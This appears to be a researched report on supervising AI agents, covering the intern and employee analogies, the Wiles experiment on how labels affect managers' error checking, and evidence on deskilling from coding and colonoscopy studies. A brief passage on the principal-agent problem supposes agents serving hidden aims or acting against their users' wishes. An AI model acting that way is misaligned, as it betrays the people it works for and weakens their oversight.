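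### From software to staff member

Some companies described AI as staff before agents were common. In summer 2024, the software company Lattice announced AI "employees" that it would onboard, train and manage like people, but it backed away from part of the plan after criticism (Rogelberg, *Adding AI 'employees' is backfiring by creating new office scapegoats*, 2026). Every's *What Happens When AI Joins the Org Chart?* (2025) highlights a January 2025 prediction by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that agents might "join the workforce" that year.

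Ferrazzi and Smith (2026), in *Your AI agent can be a teammate*, credit Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, with comparing AI to an intern. They say an AI needs a defined role, enough context, clear assignments and regular evaluation of where it is reliable. It can produce a first draft, but a person has to check it and supply the judgement the AI lacks. In an opinion article, Branch, of the advocacy group Public Citizen, similarly compares agents to "any junior staffer" who needs close guidance before taking on real responsibility. The headline of *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* (Goldman, 2026) quotes a less flattering comparison, with "a toddler that needs to be overseen".

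The intern analogy suggests that a programmer who delegates the online shop's spreadsheet feature to an agent should explain how refunds work, expect the agent to do some parts well and others badly, read the result, and take responsibility if a customer gets the wrong file. Experienced developers already did most of this when researchers observed them working with agents.

Calling an agent an employee goes further, because it gives the agent a place in the organisation. Fuller (2026), in *Create an Onboarding Plan for AI Agents*, recommends treating agents more like employees, with defined roles, clear limits and regular evaluation, while keeping people responsible for oversight. Fuller argues that this makes an agent's contribution easier to understand and improves adoption. A company can follow this advice without naming the agent or putting it on the organisation chart, and doing those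 things may cause harm.

### Tool, intern, service provider, teammate or expert

Ferrazzi and Smith, who work at a coaching and research firm, say people in their research often pictured agents in one of five ways.

| Picture of the agent | What the person does | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | Orders a limited task and checks the output | Too little guidance once the agent acts on its own |
| Intern | Gives context, inspects closely, corrects, and slowly widens the agent's responsibilities | Time wasted on checking work the agent already does reliably |
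| Service provider | Sets the outcome, standards and limits, and leaves the method to the agent | Losing sight of how the work is going |
| Teammate | Develops ideas and coordinates work with the agent | Assuming that it knows the organisation or shares responsibility |
| Expert | Asks for knowledge or advice the person lacks | Accepting the answer without question |

Ferrazzi and Smith's article gives no sample size or method and doesn't say what share of people held each picture, so it can't show how common the intern picture is and is more useful as a list of possibilities. They also argue that one agent may fit several pictures. It may be like an expert when it analyses a large dataset, for example, and like an intern when it faces an ambiguous situation.

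Ferrazzi and Smith cite a 2025 study by MIT Sloan Management Review and Boston Consulting Group in which 76% of executives saw agentic AI as more like a coworker than a tool. *Putting AI on the Org Chart* (Wiles, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of managers in which 31% said their leaders presented AI as an employee or teammate. The questions differ, since executives may privately see an agent as a coworker without presenting it to staff that way.

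Some managers also said their organisation framed AI as both a teammate and a tool. Where agents appeared on organisation charts or similar charts of who does what, 51% of managers said teammate and 76% said tool. A survey that allowed only one answer would miss this overlap.

### Identical documents by three supposed authors

Wiles and colleagues also tested whether the picture changes how managers check work. Emma Wiles is at Boston University, and her three coauthors are at BCG. They surveyed 1,261 managers, directors and executives in human resources (HR) and finance, then invited them to an experiment in January 2026. 857 took part, and 813 of them passed an attention check.

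Each manager had 20 minutes to review up to five documents with planted errors. HR managers got job descriptions and finance managers got budgets. The researchers randomly assigned each manager one of three accounts of who had drafted them:

- an AI tool that the manager had used
- ALEX-3, an AI employee that had reported to the manager for six months and appeared on the department's organisation chart
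- Alex, a human employee in the same position, recently hired from a similar job elsewhere.

On average, managers found about 41% of the errors in the documents, whoever the supposed author was. The AI-employee label made no significant difference to any of the main outcomes. This may be partly because about a quarter of the managers in the AI-tool and human-employee groups misidentified the supposed author when asked.

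The results differed for managers whose organisations already listed AI agents on their charts, who made up 23% of those surveyed. In the table, the AI-tool figures are averages for these managers, and the other columns add the estimated effect of each label to those averages.

| Managers whose organisations list AI agents on their charts | AI tool | AI employee | Human employee |
|---|---|---|---|
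| Share of planted errors found | 37% | 30% | 42% |
| Asked for further review when it could cost them | 50% | 72% | 36% |
| Responsibility given to themselves | 51% | 42% | 57% |
| Responsibility given to the AI | 19% | 27% | 0% |
| Responsibility given to their team | 21% | 24% | 28% |

In this group, the AI-employee label lowered managers' average error-detection score by 16% compared with the AI-tool label, from 0.44 to about 0.37, and raised requests for further review by 44%. The score, called F1, is 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), where *P* is the share of a manager's flags that marked real errors and *R* is the share of real errors that the manager flagged. For example, if documents contain 20 errors and a manager flags ten passages, seven of them correctly, *P* is 0.7, *R* is 0.35 and the score is 0.47.

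Because the researchers expected most managers to ask for another reviewer when it was free, as almost all did, they included a second version of the question. In this version, managers who asked gained three reward tickets if they had found fewer than half of the errors and lost three if they had found more. Most managers missed more than half, so asking was often the right decision. In organisations with agents on the chart, the AI-employee label raised the share of managers whose decision matched their performance by about 17 percentage points. The extra requests for review were therefore not simply a way of avoiding work. These managers checked less well but were better at getting help when they needed it, although a colleague then had to do the checking.

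### How much weight the org-chart result can bear

Roughly 60 managers in organisations with agents on the chart saw each label, if their share was the same in the experiment as in the survey. The difference between the two kinds of organisation was clear for requests for further review, moderately clear for the F1 score, and significant only at the looser 10% level for responsibility. The trial's public registration, *AI Framing and Review Behavior* (Bedard et al., 2026), lists the labels and outcomes but no comparison of organisations by their charts. The detailed analysis plan isn't public, so outsiders can't tell whether the researchers planned this comparison in advance. A difference that appears in one of several possible subgroups is more likely to be due to chance than one that researchers predicted.

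Besides chance, differences between the organisations could explain the result. Wiles and colleagues randomly assigned the labels, but not which organisations had agents on their charts, and those that did were larger and more often in technology or finance. The researchers found no similar pattern when they divided managers by company size, by whether they worked in technology, or by daily AI use. That makes those explanations less likely, but having agents on the chart could still reflect some other difference in how these organisations work.

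The human-employee column is the least certain part of the table. Krass writes in *Adding AI to the Org Chart?* that managers checked most carefully when they believed a person had done the work. The estimates for this group suggest the same, but the researchers assume in their main model that labelling work as a human's has the same effect in every organisation. On that assumption, these managers reviewed a human's work about as well as a tool's.

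Wiles explains the result in terms of who feels responsible for mistakes. In *We're only starting to grasp the pitfalls of using AI at work* (2026), a New York Times article reprinted in The Star, she suggests that people who manage humans think "if someone on my team makes a mistake, that's on me". They also take responsibility for what they make with a tool, but may treat an AI employee's mistakes as a problem for the technology team or the executives who wanted the AI. One manager interviewed for the research described how colleagues talk about their agent: "Kevin made a mistake. Why did Kevin make a mistake?"

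If this explanation is right, the intern analogy isn't harmful in itself, because someone who really treated ALEX-3 as an intern would check its work closely. The danger is that calling it an employee suggests someone else has already vetted it, as Wiles says in HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*. The proposed remedy is to name a person responsible for each agent and its mistakes.

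### Why press reports say 18%

Many news reports say that managers caught 18% fewer errors. That figure appears in a May 2026 *Harvard Business Review* article by Wiles's co-authors and a colleague, which BCG's *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026) summarises. Other outlets then repeated it, including MIT Technology Review in O’Donnell's *AI agents are not your “coworkers”* (2026). The 18% doesn't seem to correct the paper's 16%, because HCAMag describes a July 2026 version of the paper, with a new subtitle, that still gives 16%.

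The two figures most likely measure different things. In the March draft, the share of errors that managers found fell from 37% to 30%, a drop of about 19%. "Fewer errors caught" describes that share better than it describes the F1 score. Rounding or a small change in the analysis could explain the remaining percentage point.

More seriously, many of these reports leave out the condition that the organisation has AI agents on its organisation chart. The BCG summary gives the 18% alongside shifts in responsibility of nine and eight percentage points, which match the results for organisations that meet this condition. Readers of the summary, or of O'Donnell and Rogelberg, would assume the finding applies to managers in general, for whom the experiment found no significant effect. The Star and HCAMag include the condition.

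Rogelberg also reports that participants who had the AI employee worried more about AI replacing them, but in the March draft the label had no significant effect on worries about job security. In the survey, managers whose leaders described AI as an employee or teammate did worry more, but those leaders may differ in other ways, such as planning more job cuts.

### When people take the blame themselves

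Other experiments from 2026 seem to show the reverse. Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, asked 1,801 people to read about a two-person team that processed loan applications at a bank. One member was always human, and the other was either a human or an AI. In the scenario, an internal investigation found that the team had made a mistake, such as discriminating against applicants or lending people more than they could repay, but didn't identify which member had caused it.

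Participants divided responsibility between the two on a scale from 0 to 100, where 100 meant that the person they were judging bore all of it. In some cases, participants imagined being that person.

| Participants | Whose share they judged | Working with an AI | Working with a colleague |
|---|---|---|---|
| 302 | Their own | 48 | 41 |
| 602 | An employee's, after serious harm | 65–66 | 51 |
| | An employee's, after a filing error | 65 | 54 |
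| 296 | Their own | 59 | 48 |
| 601 | An employee's | 64 | 55 |
| | Their own | 56 | 45 |

People consistently put more responsibility on the human when the other team member was an AI. Nyilasy and colleagues suggest that people see an AI as working within limits that others set, so the human is the one who could have questioned or overruled the decision. In the experiment with 602 people, differences in how independent each team member seemed accounted for about 44% of the effect. However, the researchers asked about independence after responsibility, so some participants may have adjusted their second answer to fit their first.

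The experiments were not preregistered, and participants knew that nobody would discipline them over a hypothetical loan. A loan officer who could lose their job might accept less of the blame.

These results conflict with those of Wiles and colleagues less than they appear to. Nyilasy and colleagues compared an AI with a human colleague, whereas Wiles and colleagues mainly compared two descriptions of an AI. In the Wiles experiment, managers at organisations without AI agents on their organisation charts took about four percentage points more responsibility for an AI employee's work than for a human employee's. The difference was in the direction Nyilasy and colleagues would predict, but it was not statistically significant.

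The disagreement appears only in organisations with agents on their org charts. Managers there took less responsibility for an AI employee's work than for a human's, by about six points in the main model and 15 in the table above, but they still put more responsibility on themselves (42%) than on the AI (27%). A job title and a place on the chart might make an agent seem more independent, which would weaken the mechanism that Nyilasy and colleagues describe. To test this, researchers could give the loan scenario to people in both kinds of organisation and vary whether the AI has a title.

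### Where an agent differs from a junior colleague

The analogy between AI and junior staff is weakest when it comes to teaching. *Management by delegation*, in which staff get a goal and some limits and choose their own method, depends on skilled staff and regular feedback. *Organizational Practices and Socio-Technical Design of Human-Centered AI* (2026) notes that making these decisions motivates employees and gives them a chance to develop. When the programmer at the shop explains refunds to a junior colleague, part of the purpose is to train someone who may later run the whole system.

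Feedback to an agent can also last, but someone usually has to record it. The metacircuits blog post *Same person, different context, different needs* calls most agent tools "basically amnesiac". Programmers who keep files of instructions for their agents are working around that problem. A junior colleague who once got refunds wrong may think to ask about gift cards next time, but an agent with a note about refunds might not make the connection. The agent may improve suddenly when a new model arrives, though the programmer will have had little to do with that.

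This probably makes delegating to an agent less rewarding for people who like teaching. After the review task, Wiles and colleagues asked managers whether they would give feedback or coaching to help the drafter of the documents improve. About 84% agreed in the AI-tool group, 87% in the AI-employee group and 92% in the human-employee group. Only the human-employee group differed significantly from the AI-tool group. Managers were quite willing to coach software, though they may have been more interested in getting better documents than in teaching.

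Managers were more willing to trust a person than an AI with decisions. About 66% of those in the human-employee group favoured giving an assistant like theirs full or partial authority to decide, compared with 48% in the AI-employee group and 43% in the AI-tool group. An intern usually earns such authority over time, but most managers in the human-employee group would have given it to a recent hire after spending 20 minutes reviewing the same flawed documents as the other groups. The managers' answers therefore seem to reflect what they believe about people and AI in general.

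Working with an agent may also be less sociable. Bloomberg Government's *AI Agents Make Humans More Productive, MIT Researchers Say* (2025) describes early results from an experiment in which people working with AI sent 23% fewer social messages. That saves time, but some managers enjoy the conversation that comes with having a junior colleague.

An AI agent's speed also changes the manager's day. A junior programmer who finishes one feature a day gives the manager one review to do and leaves time for other work. An agent can return its next change before the programmer supervising it has finished reading the last one. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) says it is crucial to establish how many agents one expert can oversee without too much fatigue or too many errors.

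An agent can also draw on more knowledge than a junior in many subjects, but it often has less information about the organisation. Ferrazzi and Smith report that in the Procter & Gamble experiment, AI helped commercial staff propose more technical ideas and research staff propose more commercial ones. A manager can usually tell when an intern lacks the knowledge for a task, but a programmer may ask an agent for help because the subject is unfamiliar, and then be unable to judge the answer.

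The quality of an AI's work can also vary in ways that are hard to predict. Ju and Aral (2025), in *Collaborating with AI Agents*, randomly assigned 2,234 people to work with either a person or an AI on advertisements for a think tank. Teams with AI produced 50% more advertisements per worker than teams of two people. Their text was better but their images were worse, so a manager who judged the AI by its text would have trusted it too much with images.

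An AI can also make mistakes that would be odd in a person. *Reading Is Not Using* (2026) discusses an investor who asks an AI to read a company's hundred-page filing and recommend whether to buy. The AI may quote a loan condition correctly but not take it into account in its recommendation. If a junior analyst found the condition, a manager could be fairly confident that the analyst understood its importance, but with an AI the manager has to check separately that the condition affected the recommendation.

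Vague instructions cause trouble with both AI agents and junior staff. In *We Interviewed A.I. Agents. They Nailed Your Co-Workers’ Worst Habits*, Ferrazzi (2026) describes asking an agent to summarise "the latest client coaching conversation" when there were three recordings, two sets of notes and an email thread containing the most important issue. The agent produced an answer that looked right at first. A new employee might have made the same guess, but might also have asked which conversation Ferrazzi meant.

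Accountability is the other major difference. A manager can praise, retrain, reassign or dismiss a junior employee, so the employee has reasons to take care. As BCG's Matthew Kropp told Rogelberg, "There's no performance reviews for AI." Some companies give their agents performance targets, but an agent has no salary or career to lose, so people bear all the consequences of its mistakes.

### Agents as contractors

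Outsourcing is a better comparison for some work. Someone who hires a contractor agrees on the result, standards and limits, then leaves the method to the contractor and inspects what comes back. Ferrazzi and Smith's "service provider" works this way. Their example is a procurement agent that handles purchases from start to finish and refers unusual decisions to a person. They also mention Rivio.ai, a start-up that builds such agents to do work companies used to give to outside or offshore teams.

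The contractor comparison avoids the least convincing part of the intern analogy, since clients don't hire contractors to develop the contractors' careers. It also fits agents that work unattended for hours better than agents that are given a few steps at a time. Programmers work much as a client does when they approve a plan, leave the agent alone and review the finished change, but they are closer to someone training a new colleague when they watch every edit and correct the agent midway.

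But a client can hold a contractor to an agreement. Suppose a contractor charges the shop $600 for the spreadsheet feature and gets the refunds wrong. The shop can ask for a correction at no extra cost, and may recover some of its losses if customers have already received faulty files. An agent might cost $10 per attempt, plus $50 of the programmer's time to review each one. Three attempts come to only $180, but the shop pays for the failed ones and bears any losses from a mistake that the programmer misses. (These numbers are invented.)

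Clients also worry that contractors will serve their own interests, for example by doing the minimum the contract requires. Economists call this the principal-agent problem, after the principal who delegates and the agent who does the work. *Intelligent AI Delegation*, published in February 2026, says that most AI agents at that time arguably had no hidden agenda, though they could still behave in ways their users did not want. It predicts that the problem will change when agents act for several people or companies with different aims. A programmer may therefore have less reason to suspect an AI agent's motives than a contractor's, but has to check the work of both.

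### How little is known about the feeling itself

None of the main experiments described here measured how delegating to an AI feels compared with delegating to a person. Wiles and colleagues recorded how well managers checked documents, whether they asked for help and whom they held responsible. Nyilasy and colleagues asked about responsibility for imaginary mistakes, and Ju and Aral measured what teams produced.

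The closest evidence is about whether managers would be comfortable with AI employees. About 58% of managers in the AI-tool group said they would feel comfortable managing one, but only 35% were comfortable with having an AI agent on their organisation's chart. The share comfortable with managing an AI employee was 11 percentage points higher among those who had just reviewed work attributed to ALEX-3. But being comfortable with managing an AI is different from enjoying it, and spending 20 minutes on documents that never improve is not much like supervising anyone.

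*Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* (2026) notes that researchers have studied trust in AI extensively but have paid less attention to when people hand over control and how much oversight they keep. It proposes recording how much of a task people delegate, what they check afterwards and when they take the work back. These records would show whether someone supervises an agent as closely as a junior colleague, but not whether the two feel alike, since a manager might check both equally often but enjoy talking to one and dread talking to the other.

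A direct comparison would need people who supervise both junior staff and AI agents. They could rate their enjoyment, effort and sense of responsibility after each delegated task, and researchers would match the tasks for difficulty. The study would have to last at least several months, because a new colleague may be hard work at first and a pleasure to work with only later.

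## Loss of skill and the ability to supervise

Managers who check a junior colleague's code have usually written a lot of code themselves. Programmers who supervise agents write much less, and some new programmers may never write much at all. If they can't tell good code from bad, they can't supervise agents properly, however much they enjoy the work. There is fairly good evidence that people learn less about a new task when they let AI do it for them. It is much less certain that experienced people lose skills they already have.

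### Losing a skill, never learning it and no longer needing it

*Who Will Become the Next Senior?* (2026) defines deskilling as the erosion of expertise when automated systems absorb tasks that used to require practice. In everyday use, the word covers three different changes, which could all happen at the online shop:

- A programmer who has debugged the shop's code for ten years hands this work to an agent. Two years later, the programmer takes much longer to find a fault without help.
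- A new programmer uses an agent from the first day and never learns to trace a fault through the code.
- Neither programmer remembers the exact command for formatting a date, but an agent can supply it in seconds, so neither needs to.

To show that people have lost a skill, researchers have to test the same people without AI, both before and after they start using it. A study of whether people fail to learn a skill has to compare learners who have AI with learners who don't. Tests of skill can't show whether people still need the skill, which depends on what AI tools do reliably.

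### Bainbridge's ironies

The argument that automation weakens the skills of the people who supervise it is much older than AI assistants. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made it in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial control rooms, with some examples from aircraft.

Designers automate the parts of a job that they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, who must watch the system and take over when it fails. Taking over is harder than routine control because something has usually gone wrong and the plant needs unusual actions. The operator therefore needs more skill than before but has had less practice. Physical skills fade without use, and people recall knowledge more easily if they use it often. They gain this kind of knowledge only by trying things and seeing the results, so classroom teaching can't replace practice.

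An operator who takes over suddenly also doesn't know what has been happening. Bainbridge notes that people who ran a process by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it, but an emergency leaves no time for this. Even highly motivated people can't keep watching for a rare event for more than about half an hour. If a company installed the computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, the operator is in a poor position to judge those decisions.

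Bainbridge feared that automated plants were relying on operators who had learned their skills by running the plants by hand, and that later operators would lack those skills. One remedy was to let operators control the process by hand for a short time in each shift. Another was practice on simulators, though these can't reproduce faults that nobody has foreseen. Operators of the most reliable systems might need the most training, because they have so few real faults to learn from. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, a later review, found that technology had become faster and more reliable but the ironies remained.

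Much of this applies to coding agents, and Anthropic's study of its own staff calls the problem the "paradox of supervision". But a programmer can usually stop an agent and spend a day studying the code, which a pilot or plant operator can't do. Agents also still make enough mistakes to give their supervisors practice. Suppose a programmer reviews two features a day and one in ten contains a serious mistake. The programmer then has about one serious mistake to find each week. If agents improve until only one feature in 200 has such a mistake, the programmer has one to find about every five months, and is more likely to miss it. (These numbers are invented.)

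### Learning a new library with and without AI

A randomized trial provides the best evidence on failure to learn. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied 52 programmers working with Trio, a library (a package of ready-made code) for writing programs that do several things at once. They all used the language Python at least weekly but had never used Trio. Half had a chat assistant, built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, that could see their code and write complete solutions. Both groups received written instructions and could search the web.

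The programmers had up to 35 minutes for two tasks and were supposed to work as fast as they could. In one task, they wrote a timer that printed every passing second while other functions ran. Everyone then took a 14-question quiz, worth 27 points, without AI. It tested whether they could find faults and read code, and whether they understood Trio's main concepts. Shen and Tamkin left out questions on writing code because people can easily correct syntax errors with a web search or an AI.

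The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on average. If AI made no difference, a gap this large would appear in only about one in a hundred such trials. The paper describes the gap as 17%, although 4.15 points is about 15% of the total. The Decoder's *AI coding tools hurt learning unless you ask why, Anthropic study finds* gives average scores of around 50% with AI and 65% without.

The group with AI took about 23 minutes and the group without it about 25, a difference that could easily be due to chance. However, four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time on the second task, while everyone with AI finished it. Without the time limit, AI's speed advantage might have been clearer.

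The gap in scores was largest for questions about debugging. Programmers without AI typically ran into three errors during the tasks, compared with one for those with AI, and more of the errors without AI came from misunderstanding Trio. Shen and Tamkin think people learned by resolving these errors. Both groups said they enjoyed the tasks, so enjoyment was a poor guide to how much they had learned. Afterwards, some people in the AI group said they had been "lazy" or still had gaps in their understanding.

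Shen and Tamkin also watched screen recordings to see how people had used the assistant.

| What people did with the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average time, minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 86% | 24 |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 |
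| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 35% | 22 |
| Repeatedly had it find faults or check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 |

People who asked only about concepts scored about as well as the average person without AI, and took only two and a half minutes longer than those who delegated everything. People who typed out the AI's code by hand did not score noticeably better than those who pasted it, so the benefit probably came from thinking about the code. But the groups were tiny, and people chose how to use the assistant. Someone who already understood this type of programming might have been more likely to ask about concepts and would have done better on the quiz anyway.

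Other trials also suggest that explanations help more than solutions. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes one by Contractor and Reyes with 211 participants, in which access to an assistant raised scores on a later unaided test by 0.27 standard deviations. Most of the gain remained a week later. The gain was concentrated among people who had asked for explanations, while those who had used the assistant to generate text lost their gains once they no longer had it. In another set of trials, with 1,222 participants in total, people who had used AI later did about 0.42 standard deviations worse without it. The harm was concentrated among those who had asked for solutions rather than hints. Here too, people chose what to ask for, so researchers would have to assign the type of request at random to find out whether it causes the difference.

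Experience did not seem to protect programmers in Shen and Tamkin's trial. Average scores were lower with AI at every level of experience, and more than half of the participants had been coding for at least seven years. Of the studies described here, this one comes closest to testing experienced programmers, but it measured what they learned about an unfamiliar library in an hour, so it can't show whether they were losing older skills. Shen and Tamkin tested only a chat assistant, but they expect agents to reduce learning further because agents require even less from the user.

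### Colonoscopies without AI after AI arrived

Medicine has more direct evidence on whether experienced people lose a skill. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 doctors who use colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel, to find adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer. Each doctor had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. At the end of 2021, their four Polish centres introduced an AI system that marks suspected growths on the screen. The system was switched on only some days, so the doctors still did some examinations without it.

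In the three months before AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. In the three months after, they found one in 22.4% of the 648 patients they examined without AI. The drop was six percentage points, with a confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5, and it remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

This was an observational study that compared two periods, and other things changed between them:

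- Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, which left the centres free to take more patients from waiting lists. Examinations, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas for reasons the researchers could not adjust for, and busier doctors may have looked less carefully.
- The researchers had no data on how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which can strongly affect how much they find.
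- Detection fell most at the centres where it had been highest. This could happen without any loss of skill if those centres had found unusually many adenomas by chance in the first period.

Zhou (2025) adds in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* that it is unclear from the paper whether all the later patients had been randomly assigned to an unaided examination.

With the AI on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, a lower rate than they had achieved unaided before it was introduced, though the difference could be due to chance. Since AI raises detection in most trials, the low rate suggests either that the later patients had fewer adenomas or that the doctors' own performance had fallen by more than the AI could make up for.

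Three months is also a short time for a doctor with decades of experience to forget what an adenoma looks like. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who get used to AI may become less motivated, focused and responsible when they work without it. Such a change in attention could reverse much faster than a loss of skill.

A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows the share of patients in whom doctors found adenomas (the Polish study) or polyps of at least 5 mm (the Norwegian trial), so the figures are comparable within a row but not between countries.

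| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after it arrived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% (on days when the AI was off) |
| Norway, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% (after the AI was gone) |
| Norway, inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% (after the AI was gone) |

In the Norwegian trial, the only statistically significant change was the rise among inexperienced doctors while they had AI. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish drop may have been temporary, because the doctors there still used AI on other days. But the Norwegian results can't rule out a small loss. Some of the inexperienced doctors did few examinations in the last phase, and the experienced ones gained nothing from the AI, so they may never have relied on it.

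Pedersen and colleagues also discuss a study by Okumura and colleagues in which unaided detection did not decline over three years. An editorial about that study, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls this result "a reassuring signal". But doctors may have improved for other reasons during that time, which could hide a loss. Together, the three studies give little reason to think that this kind of AI causes a lasting loss of skill.

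Programmers may have more to lose than these doctors, because a doctor using AI still moves the camera and looks at the whole bowel, while a programmer using an agent may stop writing and debugging code altogether. Researchers could test for a loss by measuring how well experienced programmers find faults by hand before and after a year of using agents, and comparing them with similar programmers who still code by hand. Finding enough people for the comparison group might be hard, since some developers in METR's second trial held back tasks that they might have to do without AI.

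### Critical thinking in office work

People may also get less practice at judging work if they think less about what AI gives them. Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, surveyed 319 people in many occupations who used generative AI at work at least once a week. The researchers, from Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University, asked each person for three examples of using it at work and kept 936.

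People said they had thought critically in about 60% of the examples. By this they usually meant checking that the AI's answer was good enough, often by comparing it with other sources. One nurse, for example, checked an AI-written leaflet for diabetic patients against the hospital's guidelines. In most examples, people also said that the thinking took less effort with AI. The share of examples in which they said this ranged from 55% for evaluating the quality of ideas or work to 79% for understanding and organising information.

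People who trusted the AI more with a task were less likely to say they had thought critically about it. Each extra point of confidence in the AI, on a five-point scale, was associated with roughly half the odds of reporting critical thinking. For example, a 60% chance would fall to about 43% with one more point. Each extra point of confidence in their own ability to do the task was associated with odds about 30% higher. If people lose confidence as they practise less, they may check the AI's work less and so practise even less, but a survey taken at one time can't show whether this happens.

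Some workers had a good reason not to think hard, such as a trivial task. Others lacked time or knowledge. One salesperson, for example, had little time to consider the AI's answers because of a daily quota. Lee and colleagues warn that people who think critically only when the stakes are high may not get enough practice to do it well.

The survey did not test anyone's ability to think critically, so it is not evidence that AI reduced that ability. Lee and colleagues also point out that people who reported less effort may have done the same thinking with better support, left the thinking to the AI, or thought less overall. Respondents may also have confused critical thinking with mental effort in general.

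### How juniors and seniors work with agents

In *From Junior to Senior*, Feng, Yun and Wang (2026) studied ten junior software engineers, with at most one year of full-time experience, and ten seniors, with at least five. Five of the seniors helped choose a debugging task that required experience. The task was to repair a web application with three separate faults that made it freeze without showing an error message. The juniors then had 30 minutes to attempt it with Cursor's agent. The other five seniors reviewed the juniors' code and prompts without knowing whose they were.

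Both groups said that when they knew the code well, they gave AI small tasks and checked the results. One junior avoided using AI for anything they didn't think they could do themselves. When the agent started making many irrelevant edits during the task, this junior stopped it and found that the fix needed only three lines.

Seniors and juniors differed more when they did not know the code. Seniors said they used AI to explain the code, compare designs or draw diagrams, but made the design decisions themselves. Some asked narrow questions, such as which path a request takes through the program, because the answers were less likely to mislead them. Some juniors let the agent take over, and one said coding with agents was like "free-falling". Others rejected all its suggestions or preferred to ask colleagues. Several said they would not have used AI with much more time.

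This contrast may be exaggerated, because the juniors worked under time pressure while the seniors only described what they usually do. Seniors under the same pressure might also let the agent take over.

Most juniors said they understood little of the application's code after the task. Their average confidence in coding without AI fell from 3.90 to 3.30 on a five-point scale, and six of the ten gave a lower rating than before. This doesn't show that they lost any skill, and a difficult task might have shaken their confidence even without AI. One junior had noticed how dependent they had become when Copilot stopped working for a time.

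Seniors said they had developed their judgement through trial and error, which juniors get less of if an agent finds the faults. Juniors liked asking AI basic questions but still needed to talk to colleagues to understand the wider context. Feng and colleagues propose that juniors explain their most important prompts when they submit code, so a senior can correct their reasoning as well as the code. Juniors may not be free to learn by working without AI, since 16 of the 20 participants said their companies actively encouraged its use.

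A developer quoted in *An Endless Stream of AI Slop* (2026) calls the problem a "Catch-22", because people need experience to use AI well but used to get that experience by working without it. *Vibe Coding* warns that organisations that stop hiring juniors now will have no senior developers in five to ten years. This prediction assumes that someone will still need to judge code and that people can't learn to do so in some other way.

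### Compilers, calculators and skills nobody misses

Programmers have given up skills before without much harm. Early programmers wrote instructions for a particular processor. Compilers now generate those instructions from more readable languages, and most programmers today could not write them by hand. Lee and colleagues similarly note that people worried about the effects of writing, printing and calculators.

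Compilers show that people can safely lose a skill when a tool is reliable enough. But a compiler follows the fixed rules of a language, so the programmer's code determines what the finished program does. A request to an agent leaves much more unspecified, and the agent guesses the rest. A programmer who can't read the code may not notice when the agent guesses wrong, for example about how refunds should work. Shen and Tamkin accept that remembering syntax will matter less, but they argue that people who oversee AI still need to debug code, read it and understand its concepts. The comparison with compilers will become more convincing if people reading agents' code stop finding serious mistakes that tests and other tools have missed.

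AI may also give people a wider range of skills to make up for the ones they lose. There is good evidence that it widens the range of work they attempt. Maintainers with free Copilot worked in about a fifth more programming languages, and some Anthropic engineers took on work outside their specialism. In *The Evolution of Information Seeking in Software Development* (2024), an overwhelming majority of developers surveyed said they used AI to learn new technologies, but many also found them harder to understand this way. Working with more tools is also not the same as knowing more of them. In Shen and Tamkin's trial, everyone in the AI group finished both tasks with Trio, but on average they understood it less well than people who had worked without AI.

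### Leaving the checking to AI

People might not need to keep the skill of checking code if AI did the checking, and some developers already have agents review other agents' work. But Bainbridge asked who would notice if an automatic alarm stopped working properly, and the same problem applies to AI reviewers.

Several reviewers catch more faults than one only if they miss different things. Suppose two reviewing agents each miss 10% of serious faults. If their misses are unrelated, only 1% of faults get past both. But if 6% of the faults come from a requirement the programmer forgot to mention, so that neither agent can detect them, slightly more than 6% get past both. Catching those faults requires someone who knows what the shop wants, but that person may not need to be able to read code. AI reviewers could therefore make knowledge of the business more important to supervision and programming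 skill less important.

There is little evidence yet on how many faults get through when people leave the checking to AI. *Agentic AI in the Software Development Lifecycle* (2026) predicts that human review will limit how much work agents can do, and recommends research on tools that speed up review by summarising changes and generating tests.

### Practising on purpose

The evidence for deliberate practice is better, at least for people learning something new. In the trials described above, people who asked AI for explanations or hints generally learned more than those who asked for solutions, though part of the difference may be because the people who chose to ask for explanations or hints already differed from the others. *Agents That Teach* (2026) argues that coding agents should help developers learn as they work, because developers used to learn by searching for answers, reading explanations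 and comparing solutions. *Agentic AI in the Software Development Lifecycle* recommends teaching people to divide up tasks, write prompts, review results and recognise when not to delegate.

The evidence is weaker for experienced programmers who want to keep a skill. Bainbridge's suggestion to work by hand regularly is plausible, and half of the agent users in Wu and colleagues' survey kept some tasks for themselves to understand a problem or practise. But none of these studies shows how much practice is enough to keep a skill.

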